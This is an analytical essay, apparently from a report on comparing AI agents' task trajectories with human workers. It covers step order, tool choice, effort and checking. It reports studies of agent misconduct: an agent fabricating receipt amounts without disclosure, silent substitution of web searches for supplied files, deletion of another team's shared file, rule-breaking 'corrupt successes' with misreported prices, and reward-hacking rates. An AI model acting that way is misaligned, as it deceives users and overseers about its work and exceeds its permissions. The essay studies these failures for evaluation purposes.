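Software sometimes enforces the order of steps. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) describes an agent arranging a ten-person business trip from New York to Miami. The agent tried to order the airport transfer before booking the flights and hotel, and the tool returned an error because there was no confirmed destination or arrival time. The agent then booked the flights and hotel before ordering the transfer. These constraints are the easiest to find and the least dangerous to break, because the wrong order produces an error.

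Others follow from the flow of data. *AgentAbstain* (2026) defines a data dependency as one call's inputs being computed from another's output, which gives "R before T" in the receipts task. A language model can trace such links through a log, but it may miss the constraint that matters most. Mailing the total requires nothing that V produces, because the total exists as soon as the agent has typed the amounts. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses a model to build dependency graphs from agents' runs, tells the model not to draw an arrow for a step that only confirms an established fact. That is reasonable for shortening training examples, the paper's purpose, but a graph made this way would probably treat V as unnecessary.

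Rules about checking usually have to come from people. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) has a model search an agent's instructions and tool descriptions for explicit rules that one step must come before another. It then grades a violation as severe if the forbidden call went through, moderate if the agent corrected it, and minor if it was blocked. The method excludes unwritten rules by design, so it would miss an agent's failure to check the total in an office where everybody knows to do so but nobody has written it down.

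*GroundEval* (2026) has evaluators write a task's requirements in a form that software can verify, including the checks an agent must make and the evidence it may use. The requirements can also limit evidence by date. For example, an agent asked what was known on March 5 should not use a document from March 12, even if doing so leads to a correct answer.

Recorded runs can also help identify which steps must come before others. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) treats differently ordered runs of the same job as noisy versions of one partial order, and estimates that order from them. If some workers save before verifying and others verify before saving, probably neither order is necessary.

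This method can suggest constraints that don't exist and miss ones that do. If nine in ten workers verify before saving purely out of habit, there is about a 35% chance that ten recordings all show that order, making it look required. One careless worker who mails before verifying could make a real constraint look optional. It seems best to use recordings to list possible constraints, then ask someone who knows the job what would go wrong if each pair of steps were reversed.

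### Which differences in order matter

*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour that occurs without an attack, has a category for runs in which the user authorised an action but the agent carried it out wrongly. The category includes skipping the final confirmation before an irreversible operation, omitting a necessary check, acting before the prerequisites are in place, and reversing key steps. The same considerations determine which changes matter in the receipts task. The last row of the table assumes that the company requires a manager's approval.

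| Change in order | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reading receipt 7 before receipt 3 | Nothing |
| Saving before verifying | Nothing, if the agent saves again after a correction |
| Mailing before saving | A crash could lose the spreadsheet after the total has gone out |
| Typing an amount before reading its receipt | The amount has no source |
| Verifying before typing the last amount | The check misses that amount |
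| Mailing before verifying | A wrong total goes out and can't be recalled |
| Mailing before the manager approves | The agent acts without permission |

A check matters because of what it can still prevent, so its position relative to the irreversible step, M, is more important than its position in the overall sequence. V can come before or after S, or happen twice, as long as a complete check comes before M. If the total happened to be right, an outcome check won't reveal whether this condition was met. If the employer also requires verification first, Y's run would be what Cao and colleagues call a corrupt success.

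An experiment in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) suggests that enforcing one such constraint can work better than enforcing a whole procedure. The baseline agent, running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, could use its tools in any order. Its rate of unauthorised writes, meaning calls that change stored data before the required verification, was 4.3%. A second version blocked every write until the agent had logged a successful verification. None of its 467 writes came too early, and it completed 49.0% of its tasks, compared with 46.2% for the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. A third version led the agent through fixed phases and restricted what it could do in each. It completed only 20.0% of its tasks, and its unauthorised-write rate was 4.4%, no better than the baseline's.

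The single rule raised the average cost of a task from about 0.9 to 2.2 cents, which is a small price where a write could do real damage. But the rule guarantees only that the agent logged a verification. In the receipts task, an agent could satisfy the same kind of rule by recording that it had checked the total without looking at any of the scans.

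## Comparing the choice of tools

An agent can take the same steps as a person, in the same order, but use different tools for nearly all of them. This is often harmless, but agents also switch tools when the proper one doesn't work, and the switch can hide that they never did the task.

### Measuring the overlap

Let $H$ be the set of tools the person used and $A$ the set the agent used. Precision is the share of the agent's tools that the person also used. Recall is the share of the person's tools that the agent also used. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

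$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap H|}{|A|}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap H|}{|H|}\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose the person doing the receipts task uses a file manager, an image viewer, a spreadsheet program and a mail program. The table shows how three imaginary agents score against that list.

| Agent | Tools | Precision | Recall | F1 |
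|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up a shop online as well | The person's four, plus a web browser | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Invents the amounts | File manager, spreadsheet program, mail program | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Writes a program | Command line, text-recognition software, mail program | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The agent that made everything up scores three times as high as the agent that wrote a program, even though the second agent may have got every amount right. The first agent would have scored a perfect 1 if it had opened the scans in the image viewer, even if it then ignored them.

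*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai et al., 2025) used related measures to test ten models on 5,670 requests. The models had to choose from 1,228 real tools in areas such as travel, finance and music, and most requests needed at least three. Exact match is how often a model chose exactly the reference tools. Inclusion, or recall, is the share of required tools that the model called. A third measure checks whether the inputs to the tools were correct, and a language model grades the final answer.

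Some requests came in two versions, one plain and one indirect. An indirect request might ask for hotels with a good record instead of telling the model to sort hotels by review score. The table gives results for two of the models on requests whose calls didn't depend on one another.

| | Claude 4, plain | Claude 4, indirect | GPT-5 mini, plain | GPT-5 mini, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 84.6% | 44.5% | 81.7% | 15.5% |
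| Inclusion | 85.5% | 66.8% | 82.5% | 58.9% |
| Correct inputs | 83.9% | 79.4% | 81.9% | 62.6% |
| Correct final answer | 90.5% | 51.7% | 83.4% | 38.0% |

These models date from 2025, so their scores matter less now than the differences between the measures. On indirect requests, GPT-5 mini called 58.9% of the required tools but chose the exact set for only 15.5% of requests. A model can therefore have a high inclusion score even when most of its runs miss a required tool or add an extra one.

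Inclusion also ignores unnecessary calls. In one case, a model that needed information about an airport in Zurich also fetched a list of every airport code. Exact match penalises that call as heavily as choosing all the wrong tools. Precision would show the difference, but TRAJECT-Bench doesn't report it. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses F1, which takes precision into account, on the same benchmark.

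The input score is often higher than the inclusion score, so it seems to cover only the tools that the model called. If so, a model can omit a third of the tools and still get a high input score.

GPT-5 mini also answered 38.0% of the indirect requests correctly. Even if every exact match led to a correct answer, at least 22.5% of the requests must have been answered correctly with a different set of tools. Some of those runs probably included an unnecessary tool call. In others, the answer may have come from the model's training data or a guess. A user would want to distinguish these cases from those in which the model found the answer with another tool, but none of the four measures does so.

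### When two tools do the same job

He, Dai and colleagues avoided part of this problem by removing duplicate tools from their benchmark. If several tools searched for flights in the same way, they kept one. A different tool name in the benchmark therefore usually means a different function. An office computer, however, has many tools that do the same job. Excel, a free spreadsheet program and three lines of Python can all add up twelve amounts, but a comparison by name treats them as unrelated.

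One remedy is to compare the tools' functions instead of their names. The receipts task needs tools for finding files, reading images, editing a spreadsheet and sending mail. The agent that wrote a program has all four functions, so its F1 rises from 0.29 to 1. The agent that invented data still has no tool for reading images and stays at 0.86, so the two are now ranked correctly. But 0.86 is far too high for worthless work, because F1 gives each function the same weight even though everything else in the task depends on reading the receipts. It's better to list the required functions and report whether the agent used each one.

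Broad groups can also hide real mistakes. Some models in TRAJECT-Bench confused Spotify's search tool with YouTube Music's. Both search for music, so they would fall into the same group, but a result from one is no use for adding a song to a playlist on the other.

Checking inputs works well when the tools match, because it can reveal that the agent typed 84 for 48 or mailed the total to the wrong address. When the tools differ, there may be no inputs to compare. For example, a person's key presses in Excel have no counterpart in a program that writes the whole file at once. The two records still share the content, so a researcher can compare the twelve amounts wherever each worker entered them.

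Some tools bundle several others. *CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could call either single tools or a bundle that ran a whole routine, such as finding a file, reading it and extracting an answer. From the same starting points, the bundle worked better in 37% of cases and single tools in 21%, with little difference in the rest. Neither choice is clearly correct, but a comparison by tool name would find nothing in common between an agent that called this bundle and a person who did the three steps separately. It therefore makes sense to break bundles into their parts before scoring, which is possible in this study because the bundles log every internal step.

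An agent can also use an unusual tool because the usual one isn't available. In one TRAJECT-Bench experiment, software selected 20 tools for each request and showed the model only those. On indirect requests, the selection contained about 58% of the required tools, and Claude 4's exact-match score fell from 44.5% to about 3%. Anyone who saw only the trajectories would blame the model, so a study that compares tool choices should state which tools each worker had.

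An agent's preference for a tool is weak evidence that the tool works, so a departure from human practice doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has found a more effective one. Li, Zhang and colleagues looked at points where a model could continue with different tools and compared its preference with how often each option had led to success. At 49% of these points, the preferred tool had a lower success rate than an alternative. If each choice was between two tools, the model did hardly better than chance. This was a pilot analysis, and the result may not apply to newer models.

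### Agents mostly write programs

Wang and colleagues found that people and agents differed mainly in the tools they used. The agents used code in 93.8% of cases, including administrative work and design, where people mostly used graphical software. To make slides, for instance, people used PowerPoint, while the agents wrote Python.

This habit still allowed agents to choose different tools. When the task was to design a company's landing page, one agent drew it with an image library, another wrote HTML, a third called an image generator, and the fourth used a program the agent's developers had built for such work.

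Agents' smaller steps matched those of people who wrote code 34.9% of the time, against 7.1% for other people, probably because of the choice of tool. Someone cleaning data in Python has to load a file, write some code and run it, whereas someone using Excel selects columns and clicks through menus. If so, much of the apparent strangeness of agents' detailed actions comes from comparing programmers with people who don't program. But 34.9% is still low, so using the same kind of tool didn't make the methods the same.

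The scaffolds probably account for some of the preference for programs. Two of the four agent systems used OpenHands, a scaffold designed mainly for coding, and the test environment came with Python and a command line. But the two general-purpose systems, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, also worked mainly through programs. The 93.8% figure describes agents that could choose whether to use programs, unlike those in Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' default setup, which had only a mouse and keyboard.

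Agents save a lot of time by working through programs. On tasks that both agents and people completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time, which would turn an hour's work into about seven minutes. These tasks may be the ones best suited to programs, since the agents failed many of the others, and the figure leaves out the time someone needs to check the result. But checking an hour-long task would have to take most of an hour to cancel the saving. A person who copies 10,000 figures will also almost certainly mistype some of them, and Wang and colleagues point out that a program is less prone to error than manual editing when there are thousands of entries.

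The agents' choice of tools also had disadvantages. The agents worked in formats such as Markdown and HTML, but people wanted Word documents and PowerPoint slides, and the conversion often failed. Agents that generated a document without looking at the finished page also tended to neglect fonts, colours and layout.

Only some of the agents' shortcomings came from their tools. Two of the three people who made the landing page designed it for phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents' versions suited only laptops. HTML works well on phones, so the agents could have made a better page with the same tools.

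### Substitutions that hid a failure

In the most worrying cases, an agent replaced a tool or source it couldn't use and continued without reporting the change. One example is the agent that invented amounts for a set of scanned bills instead of completing a step it found difficult. Wang and colleagues found no mention of the invention in the agent's written reasoning, and the spreadsheet it delivered looked finished.

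Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this behaviour. If a model gets a reward whenever it produces a file, and nothing checks how it got the contents, it gets the same reward for inventing them as for reading them. This explanation is plausible, but their study didn't test it.

In a second case, the user supplied annual company reports and asked the agent to write a report from them. The agent had trouble extracting the figures from the PDF files and searched the web for company reports instead. These documents are public, so the search may have done no harm beyond taking extra time. But the agent might have found the report for another year, or an earlier version with figures that the company later corrected. If the files had been private accounts, the search could only have found different documents.

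This substitution is harder to notice than invented data because the figures come from a real document, and an outcome check might pass them. The log does show the change, since it contains a web search where a person's record has only the supplied files. However, a search is not suspicious by itself. ChatGPT Agent searched more often than the other agents, typically to find data or background knowledge. A search deserves a closer look when it follows several failed attempts to open a file.

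Aghzal and colleagues saw a similar fallback in web agents. When their agents got stuck on a page, they often ran a Google search or went straight to an address they had guessed. Of the direct links, 32% were dead, and 16.7% of all actions took place outside the website that the task required. A dead link wastes a step but reveals the mistake. A guessed address that opens a real page with the wrong information is more dangerous, because the agent may use that information.

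The tools on offer influenced these errors. Aghzal and colleagues tried three ways for the model to specify an action:

| How the model specified an action | Invalid actions | What it did when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Described the action and the page element itself | 34.0% | Made up actions |
| Picked from a numbered list of possible actions | 2.0% | Picked arbitrarily |
| Could also search or go to an address | 3.0% | Searched or guessed a link |

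Restricting the agent to a list almost eliminated invalid actions, but the uncertainty behind them remained and led to arbitrary choices. Aghzal and colleagues recommend giving agents an action that reports uncertainty, such as asking for clarification. Without one, an agent that doesn't know what to do has to guess. In Wang and colleagues' study, Manus checked with the user more often than the other agents did, so some agents already have this option.

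Current agents may guess less often than these small 2025 models did. The models also differed from one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 relied less on searches and direct links than the other two and had the lowest share of dead links. But it also repeated failed actions the most, so an agent that makes few substitutions may be stuck.

### Four questions about a substitute tool

Since neither an unusual tool nor a familiar one proves much, each substitution needs its own assessment. Four questions cover most of what can go wrong:

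- Does the new tool use the same source of information?
- Does the agent stay within the permissions it has?
- Can someone check the result afterwards?
- Can someone undo the action?

The table applies them to three cases. In the first, an agent uses a program to extract the amounts from the twelve receipts. The second is the web search for company reports. The third comes from a safety test by the company Gray Swan, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). An agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using.

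| | Program reads the receipts | Web search replaces supplied reports | Agent deletes a shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source? | Yes, the twelve scans | Uncertain: the year or version may differ | It should have relied on which files were in use |
| Within permissions? | Yes, if the employer allows programs | Probably, unless the user wanted only the supplied files | Probably not, as another team needed the file |
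| Checkable? | Yes, if each amount has its file name beside it | Only if the agent names the reports it used | Poorly: the agent filed no report |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, by deleting the new spreadsheet | Yes, until somebody acts on the figures | Only if there is a backup |

The program passes, although it looks least like a person's work and had the lowest F1 score earlier. It also leaves a better record than typing, because a researcher can run it again and see where each amount came from. It would fail the last question if it overwrote the accounts department's master file instead of creating a new file.

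The web search could pass if the agent downloaded the same reports for the same year and said so. In this case, nobody could be sure the reports matched without comparing the documents. The deletion freed the space, as the user had literally asked, but it fails or nearly fails on every question.

A researcher shouldn't add up the answers into a single score. Invented amounts fail the first question because they have no source, and being easy to delete doesn't make up for that. A substitution that breaks a rule is unacceptable even if the result is correct. If the only problems are with the last two questions, though, an employer may be able to fix them with a backup or a better log.

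Undoing the last action is often not enough to recover a failed run. Of the failed runs that Li, Zhang and colleagues examined, 95% could not be recovered by going back one step, and 76% could not be recovered by going back four. The harmful choice may come long before anything looks wrong, so the agent needs to keep the original files until somebody has checked the final result.

The questions about permissions and undoing matter in practice, because users have reported many incidents of unauthorised access and destructive actions. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model labelled 17.2% of them as involving destructive actions and 6.6% as involving unauthorised access, and rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the incidents,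 and people seldom post about an agent that behaved well, so these figures don't measure how often such problems occur.

The same questions apply when people substitute one tool for another. A worker who uploads confidential receipts to a public chatbot may get every amount right and still break the employer's rules.

### Corrupt success by model

An agent can also use all the expected tools and still break the rules, as in many of the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found on τ-bench. If $U$ is the ordinary success rate and $U'$ is the rate of successes without any violation, the corrupt share is

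$$\frac{U-U'}{U}$$

For GPT-5 in the simulated shop, $U$ was 79% and $U'$ was 58%, so about 27% of its successes were corrupt. The table gives the results for all three models. The shares for Kimi-K2-Thinking are calculated from its published success rates.

| | Shop: success rate | Shop: corrupt share | Airline: success rate | Airline: corrupt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 27% | 60% | 27% |
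| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 56% | 48% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 76% | 40% | 78% |

In the shop, Mistral has a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi. Excluding corrupt successes lowers Mistral's rate to 16% and Kimi's to 27%. An employer choosing by the ordinary success rate alone would therefore pick the model that broke the rules more often.

A list of the tools an agent called would often not show the violations. In the airline tests, the models sometimes misstated the company's rules to customers or misreported data such as prices. These two kinds of error made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. An agent that looks up a fare and then quotes a different one has still called the right tool. But a comparison of tools could catch another of GPT-5's errors, which was sometimes promising a customer a change and then never calling the tool to make it.

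GPT-5 was also the judge, so it graded its own runs. Cao and colleagues inspected all 131 airline successes it had marked as corrupt and agreed with about 94 to 95% of the verdicts, so false alarms were uncommon. But this inspection couldn't find violations it had missed, and if GPT-5 was more lenient towards its own runs, its 27% would be too low. All violations also count equally, whether a misleading sentence or a forbidden refund.

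### Cheating rates in current models

More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure of success without properly doing the task. According to Faisal, this includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated.

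| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, far below the 62.8% that Faisal reports for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. With only 25 scenarios, the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% is too small to mean much.

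These rates aren't comparable with the corrupt shares on τ-bench. Cao and colleagues counted only successful runs and included false statements to customers, whereas Gray Swan counted all runs and looked for cheating. Gray Swan's scenarios also have to offer some way to cheat, so a rate of 8.0% doesn't mean the agent would cheat on 8 of every 100 ordinary office jobs.

The spread still limits how far anyone can generalise from a study of tool choice. Google's three models in the table range from 8.0 to 62.8%, so even a model's developer is a poor guide to its result. One model may invent an amount when a receipt is missing while another reports that the receipt is missing, so an employer who changes models has to test for this again.

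## Comparing effort, checking and stopping

Two workers can use the same tools for the same steps and still differ in how much effort they put in, how often they check their work, and when they decide they have finished. Comparisons of effort usually start by counting steps.

### The step ratio

The step ratio is the number of steps the agent took divided by the number in the human reference. If the person took 10 steps and the agent took 25, the ratio is 2.5. The ratio depends heavily on how researchers count steps, so a high one doesn't necessarily mean the agent was inefficient.

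In the receipts task, the person's record has six steps. An agent that reads one receipt, types its amount and goes on to the next takes 28, which gives a ratio of 4.7. If the researcher counts the person's twelve readings and twelve entries separately too, the person's record also has 28 steps and the ratio is 1.

Studies differ widely on how many actions agents take compared with people. Wang and colleagues found that agents took 96.4% fewer actions on tasks that both groups completed. In the A11y-CUA recordings, agents took about 40% more actions than people.

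The ratio also depends on what the agent can see. Abhyankar and colleagues gave the agent Agent S2 the same spreadsheet task in three forms. With screenshots alone, it took 14 steps. When they added a text description of everything in the window, it reached its limit of 50 steps. When they also added numbered marks to the screenshot, it took 10. This was a single task, but it shows the scaffold can change the ratio fivefold.

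Then there are the failed runs. Suppose a person needs 10 steps for each of ten tasks. An agent solves six of them in 10 steps each and fails the other four after 20 steps each. Three reasonable calculations give three different answers:

| What the researcher divides | Step ratio |
|---|---|
| Steps in successful runs only, by the human steps for those tasks | 1.0 |
| Steps in all runs, by the human steps for all tasks | 1.4 |
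| All the agent's steps per task solved, by the human steps per task | 2.3 |

The first is best for judging how directly the agent works when it succeeds. The last is closer to what an employer pays, since failed runs cost money too.

### How many steps agents waste

Abhyankar and colleagues compared the published runs of 16 agents with their shortest human paths for OSWorld. They report that the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These figures are not plain step ratios, because they come from a score that also penalises long failures:

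$$\text{WES}=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} r_t\,\frac{h_t}{a_t}\right)\left(1-\frac{\bar a_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

Here $h_t$ and $a_t$ are the human's and the agent's step counts on task $t$, and $r_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The second bracket compares the average length of a failed run with the step limit $S$. The best agent succeeded at 41.4% of the tasks, but it scored 15.6% when each action counted as a step and 9.6% when the researchers grouped actions. Its success rate was therefore about 2.7 and 4.3 times these scores.

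That division can be misleading. An agent that solved half the tasks in exactly the human number of steps, but used 80% of its step limit on each failure, would score 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. By the same calculation, it would appear to have taken five times as many steps as necessary, even though it took no extra steps on the tasks it solved.

| Agent | Step limit | Success rate | Score, single actions | Success rate ÷ score |
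|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 41.4% | 15.6% | 2.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 40.3% | 14.4% | 2.8 |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 50 | 34.5% | 6.6% | 5.2 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 23.7% | 11.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, screenshots and text | 15 | 10.9% | 8.5% | 1.3 |

GPT-4o looks the most efficient in the last column, probably because it gave up early. Its failed runs can't have averaged more than about three steps, unless it completed some tasks in fewer steps than the human path. Abhyankar and colleagues meant the score to favour agents that fail quickly, which makes sense when steps are expensive. But the score also favours an agent that quits as soon as a task looks difficult.

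All these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. An ordinary person's ratio to the shortest paths would also have been above 1.

Steps also differ in how long they take. Most agents of this kind reread their whole history before each action, so a late step could take three times as long as an early one. One agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues expect a person with basic computer experience to do in under 30 seconds.

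### When extra steps help

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They averaged the step ratio over each agent's successful runs only:

$$E=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{solved tasks } t}\frac{a_t}{h_t}$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks the agent solved, and $a_t$ and $h_t$ are again the agent's and the human's steps on task $t$. OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human, and up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. The other agents took about 1.0 times as many. But Operator also had the highest success rate, 61.3%, while four of the other five succeeded on only about 30% of the tasks. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference partly to exploration. Operator searched a site widely when it was unsure, whereas the other agents tended to commit to one route and get stuck.

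The remaining agent, Claude Computer Use 3.7, weakens this explanation because it succeeded on 56.3% of the tasks with a ratio of about 1.0. Splitting the tasks by difficulty is more informative. Xue and colleagues called a task easy if the human needed five steps or fewer. The last row of the table is calculated from their other figures.

| | Operator | Claude Computer Use 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Step ratio, successful runs | 2.6 | about 1.0 |
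| Success, all 300 tasks | 61.3% | 56.3% |
| Success, 83 easy tasks | 83.1% | 90.4% |
| Success, 217 harder tasks | about 53% | about 43% |

Operator did worse on the easy tasks and better on the harder ones, as we would expect if exploration mainly helps when the route isn't obvious. The two agents also ran on different models, so exploration may not fully explain the difference. Because the ratio covers only successes, an agent that solves only straightforward tasks will look efficient.

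Agents that take more steps don't always succeed more often. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models on a game of collecting keys on a partly visible grid. On the largest grid, GPT-5.2 averaged 85.2 steps in the games it won and won 26% of them all, while GPT-5 mini averaged 41.7 steps in its wins and won 30%. Each model played 50 games, so the difference is only two wins, but GPT-5.2's longer routes did not bring it more wins. On the smallest grid, GPT-5 mini again took the fewest steps but won less often than GPT-5.2, 34% of games compared with 48%.

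Run length is a more consistent warning sign of failure. For Operator, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Browser Use, failed runs on Online-Mind2Web had nearly twice as many steps as successful ones. Xue and colleagues attribute this mainly to repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows. Part of the difference must come from the tasks, since agents fail more often on long ones. Dividing the number of steps in each failed run by the number a human took on the same task would remove that effect.

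### Counting actions against human players

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, makes the number of actions part of the score. It consists of simple computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game. Reasoning and calls to other tools are free. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI completes it in $a$, the published examples fit the formula

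$$\text{level score}=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline to complete a level scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so an AI that completes only the first four of five levels can't score above 66.7% for the game.

When the benchmark launched, The Decoder reported that the baseline was the second-best of about ten first-time players. ARC Prize later changed it to the median of the players who completed the level, because an early lucky choice could give one person an unbeatable count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* estimates that this change and a higher cap on level scores together raised results by only about half a percentage point.

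Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score as 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with a scaffold that kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with the second kind of scaffold.

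The scaffold clearly matters. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) credits it for Astra's score, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6. But the rise from 7.78% to 62.7% without these features suggests that the model also improved a great deal.

With the second scaffold and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games. So we can no longer assume that an agent needs more trial and error than a person.

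The comparison counts actions, not total effort. A person can press a key to see what happens and lose almost nothing, whereas the model could reason at length before each move without lowering its score. That reasoning may have saved money. With the standard scaffold, the run at the highest reasoning setting cost $26,098, while the run without reasoning cost $49,791 and scored only 35.2%.

The scoring rule also suits games better than office work. A player can look at the board again without making a move, but checking the total (V) in the receipts task means reopening the scans, which takes actions. An agent scored by this formula would do best to skip that check whenever it expected the total to be right.

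### Telling useful steps from waste

Repetition is the easiest kind of waste to find. Abhyankar and colleagues studied an agent called GTA1, in which one model decides what to do and a smaller one finds the right place on the screen. They treated two consecutive steps as part of a loop if at least two of these were true:

- The written plans were similar.
- The actions were similar.
- The clicks landed within 50 pixels of each other.
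- The screen had hardly changed.

In failed runs of more than 50 steps, 66% of the steps belonged to such loops. On a task to make Bing the default search engine, the agent wasted 72 of its 100 steps in ten loops. In the longest, the planning model correctly chose to open the list of search engines, but the smaller model kept clicking near the browser's tabs. The planning model recorded each time that nothing had changed, yet the loop continued for 18 steps.

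The agent eventually recovered from 54% of its loops, abandoned its approach in 37%, and ran out of steps in 9%. A person might also click an unresponsive button three times, but would probably try something else well before clicking it 18 times.

Counting actions that change nothing is less reliable. In the A11y-CUA recordings, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found no recorded effect for 5.7% of the default agent's actions, 4.3% of sighted users' actions and 21.1% of blind users' actions. Many of the blind users' key presses in that 21.1% made the screen reader speak, which told them what was on the screen without changing it. An agent that scrolls back to reread a receipt may also appear to do nothing in a log.

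Sometimes the software causes the extra steps. In one task, users had to apply a theme called Gallery to a presentation, but the program had no direct way to select it by name. Most of the blind users and about half of the sighted ones needed unusually many actions. If an agent struggled with this task, that would not show a weakness in the agent.

Verification is harder to classify, because a check that finds nothing looks like a wasted step afterwards. What matters is whether it was worth doing beforehand. A check pays for itself if

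$$p \times q \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the work contains an error, $q$ is the chance that the check finds it, $L$ is the loss if nobody does, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a wrong total, a check finds four errors in five, a wrong total costs the company $50 to sort out, and each check costs 50 cents. The first check is worth $2. It leaves about a 1% chance of an error, so an equally good second check is worth only about 40 cents, less than it costs. In practice it would be worth even less, because repeating the same check tends to miss the same mistake.

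### Checking, correcting and asking for help

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that the default agent verified its work more often than sighted users did. They also report, without giving a count, that agents made fewer corrections than people. Both findings need some caution because the labelling instructions told the model not to start a new step for a verification, correction or retry, so the labels probably miss many of these.

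An agent may seldom correct itself because it makes few mistakes or because it doesn't notice them. This agent failed far more of the tasks than sighted users did, so it evidently left mistakes in place that people avoided or repaired. Failure to notice mistakes must therefore explain at least some of the difference.

Frequent checks help little if the agent checks the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues saw that most agents, after creating a file, confirmed that it existed or looked at its contents. In the receipts task, confirming that the spreadsheet exists would not reveal that the agent had typed 84 for 48. A researcher can test whether the agent would catch such an error by changing one amount in the spreadsheet before V.

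People checked their work midway too, especially the proficient ones. Some opened a file to see whether an image had come out properly, and others went over a calculation. They checked more often when a program had produced the result. Someone who types figures into a spreadsheet sees each one appear, so some of the checking happens during the typing and doesn't show up in the log as a separate step. Agents mostly work through programs, so they probably need more explicit checks than a person using ordinary office software, and those checks are worth a higher step ratio.

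People also reread the instructions during long tasks, while the agents didn't. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent usually has the instructions in its context at every step and can consult them without leaving a trace in the log.

Checking someone else's work can take longer than doing it yourself. People who had an AI tool do their whole task were 17.7% slower than people who worked unaided, partly because they had to verify and debug the result, though this figure comes from only about three people. Those who used AI for single steps were 24.3% faster than people who worked unaided.

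Agents also left out things that people did alongside the main task, such as looking for help and closing unneeded windows. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues counted 45 different goals in the default agent's records and 86 in the sighted users', but there were eight sighted users and only one agent, so the people were bound to show more variety. The help-seeking came mainly from blind users, some of whom turned to online guides or a screen-reader assistant when they got stuck.

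Neither omission is necessarily a fault. An agent may already know how to export a PDF, and an open window does no harm on a test machine that software resets after each run. But leaving a spreadsheet open on a shared drive can prevent colleagues from editing it.

Agents can also ask the user for help, and only the user can settle some questions. If a receipt shows one amount before tax and another after, no online guide can tell the agent which one the accounts department wants. Of the four agent systems that Wang and colleagues tested, Manus asked the user for confirmation or approval 12.5 to 37.5% more often than the others. But a raw count doesn't distinguish necessary questions, such as which amount to enter, from unnecessary ones, such as whether the agent may open a folder. A better test would give the agent two versions of the task, one clear and one with a real ambiguity, and compare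 how often it asks in each.

### Four ways to stop

An agent's decision to stop can go right or wrong in different ways, and each needs its own measure.

| Situation | Example | Human comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, and stops | Mails the correct total and ends the run | The point at which most recorded people stopped | Share of runs that pass the outcome check when the agent stops |
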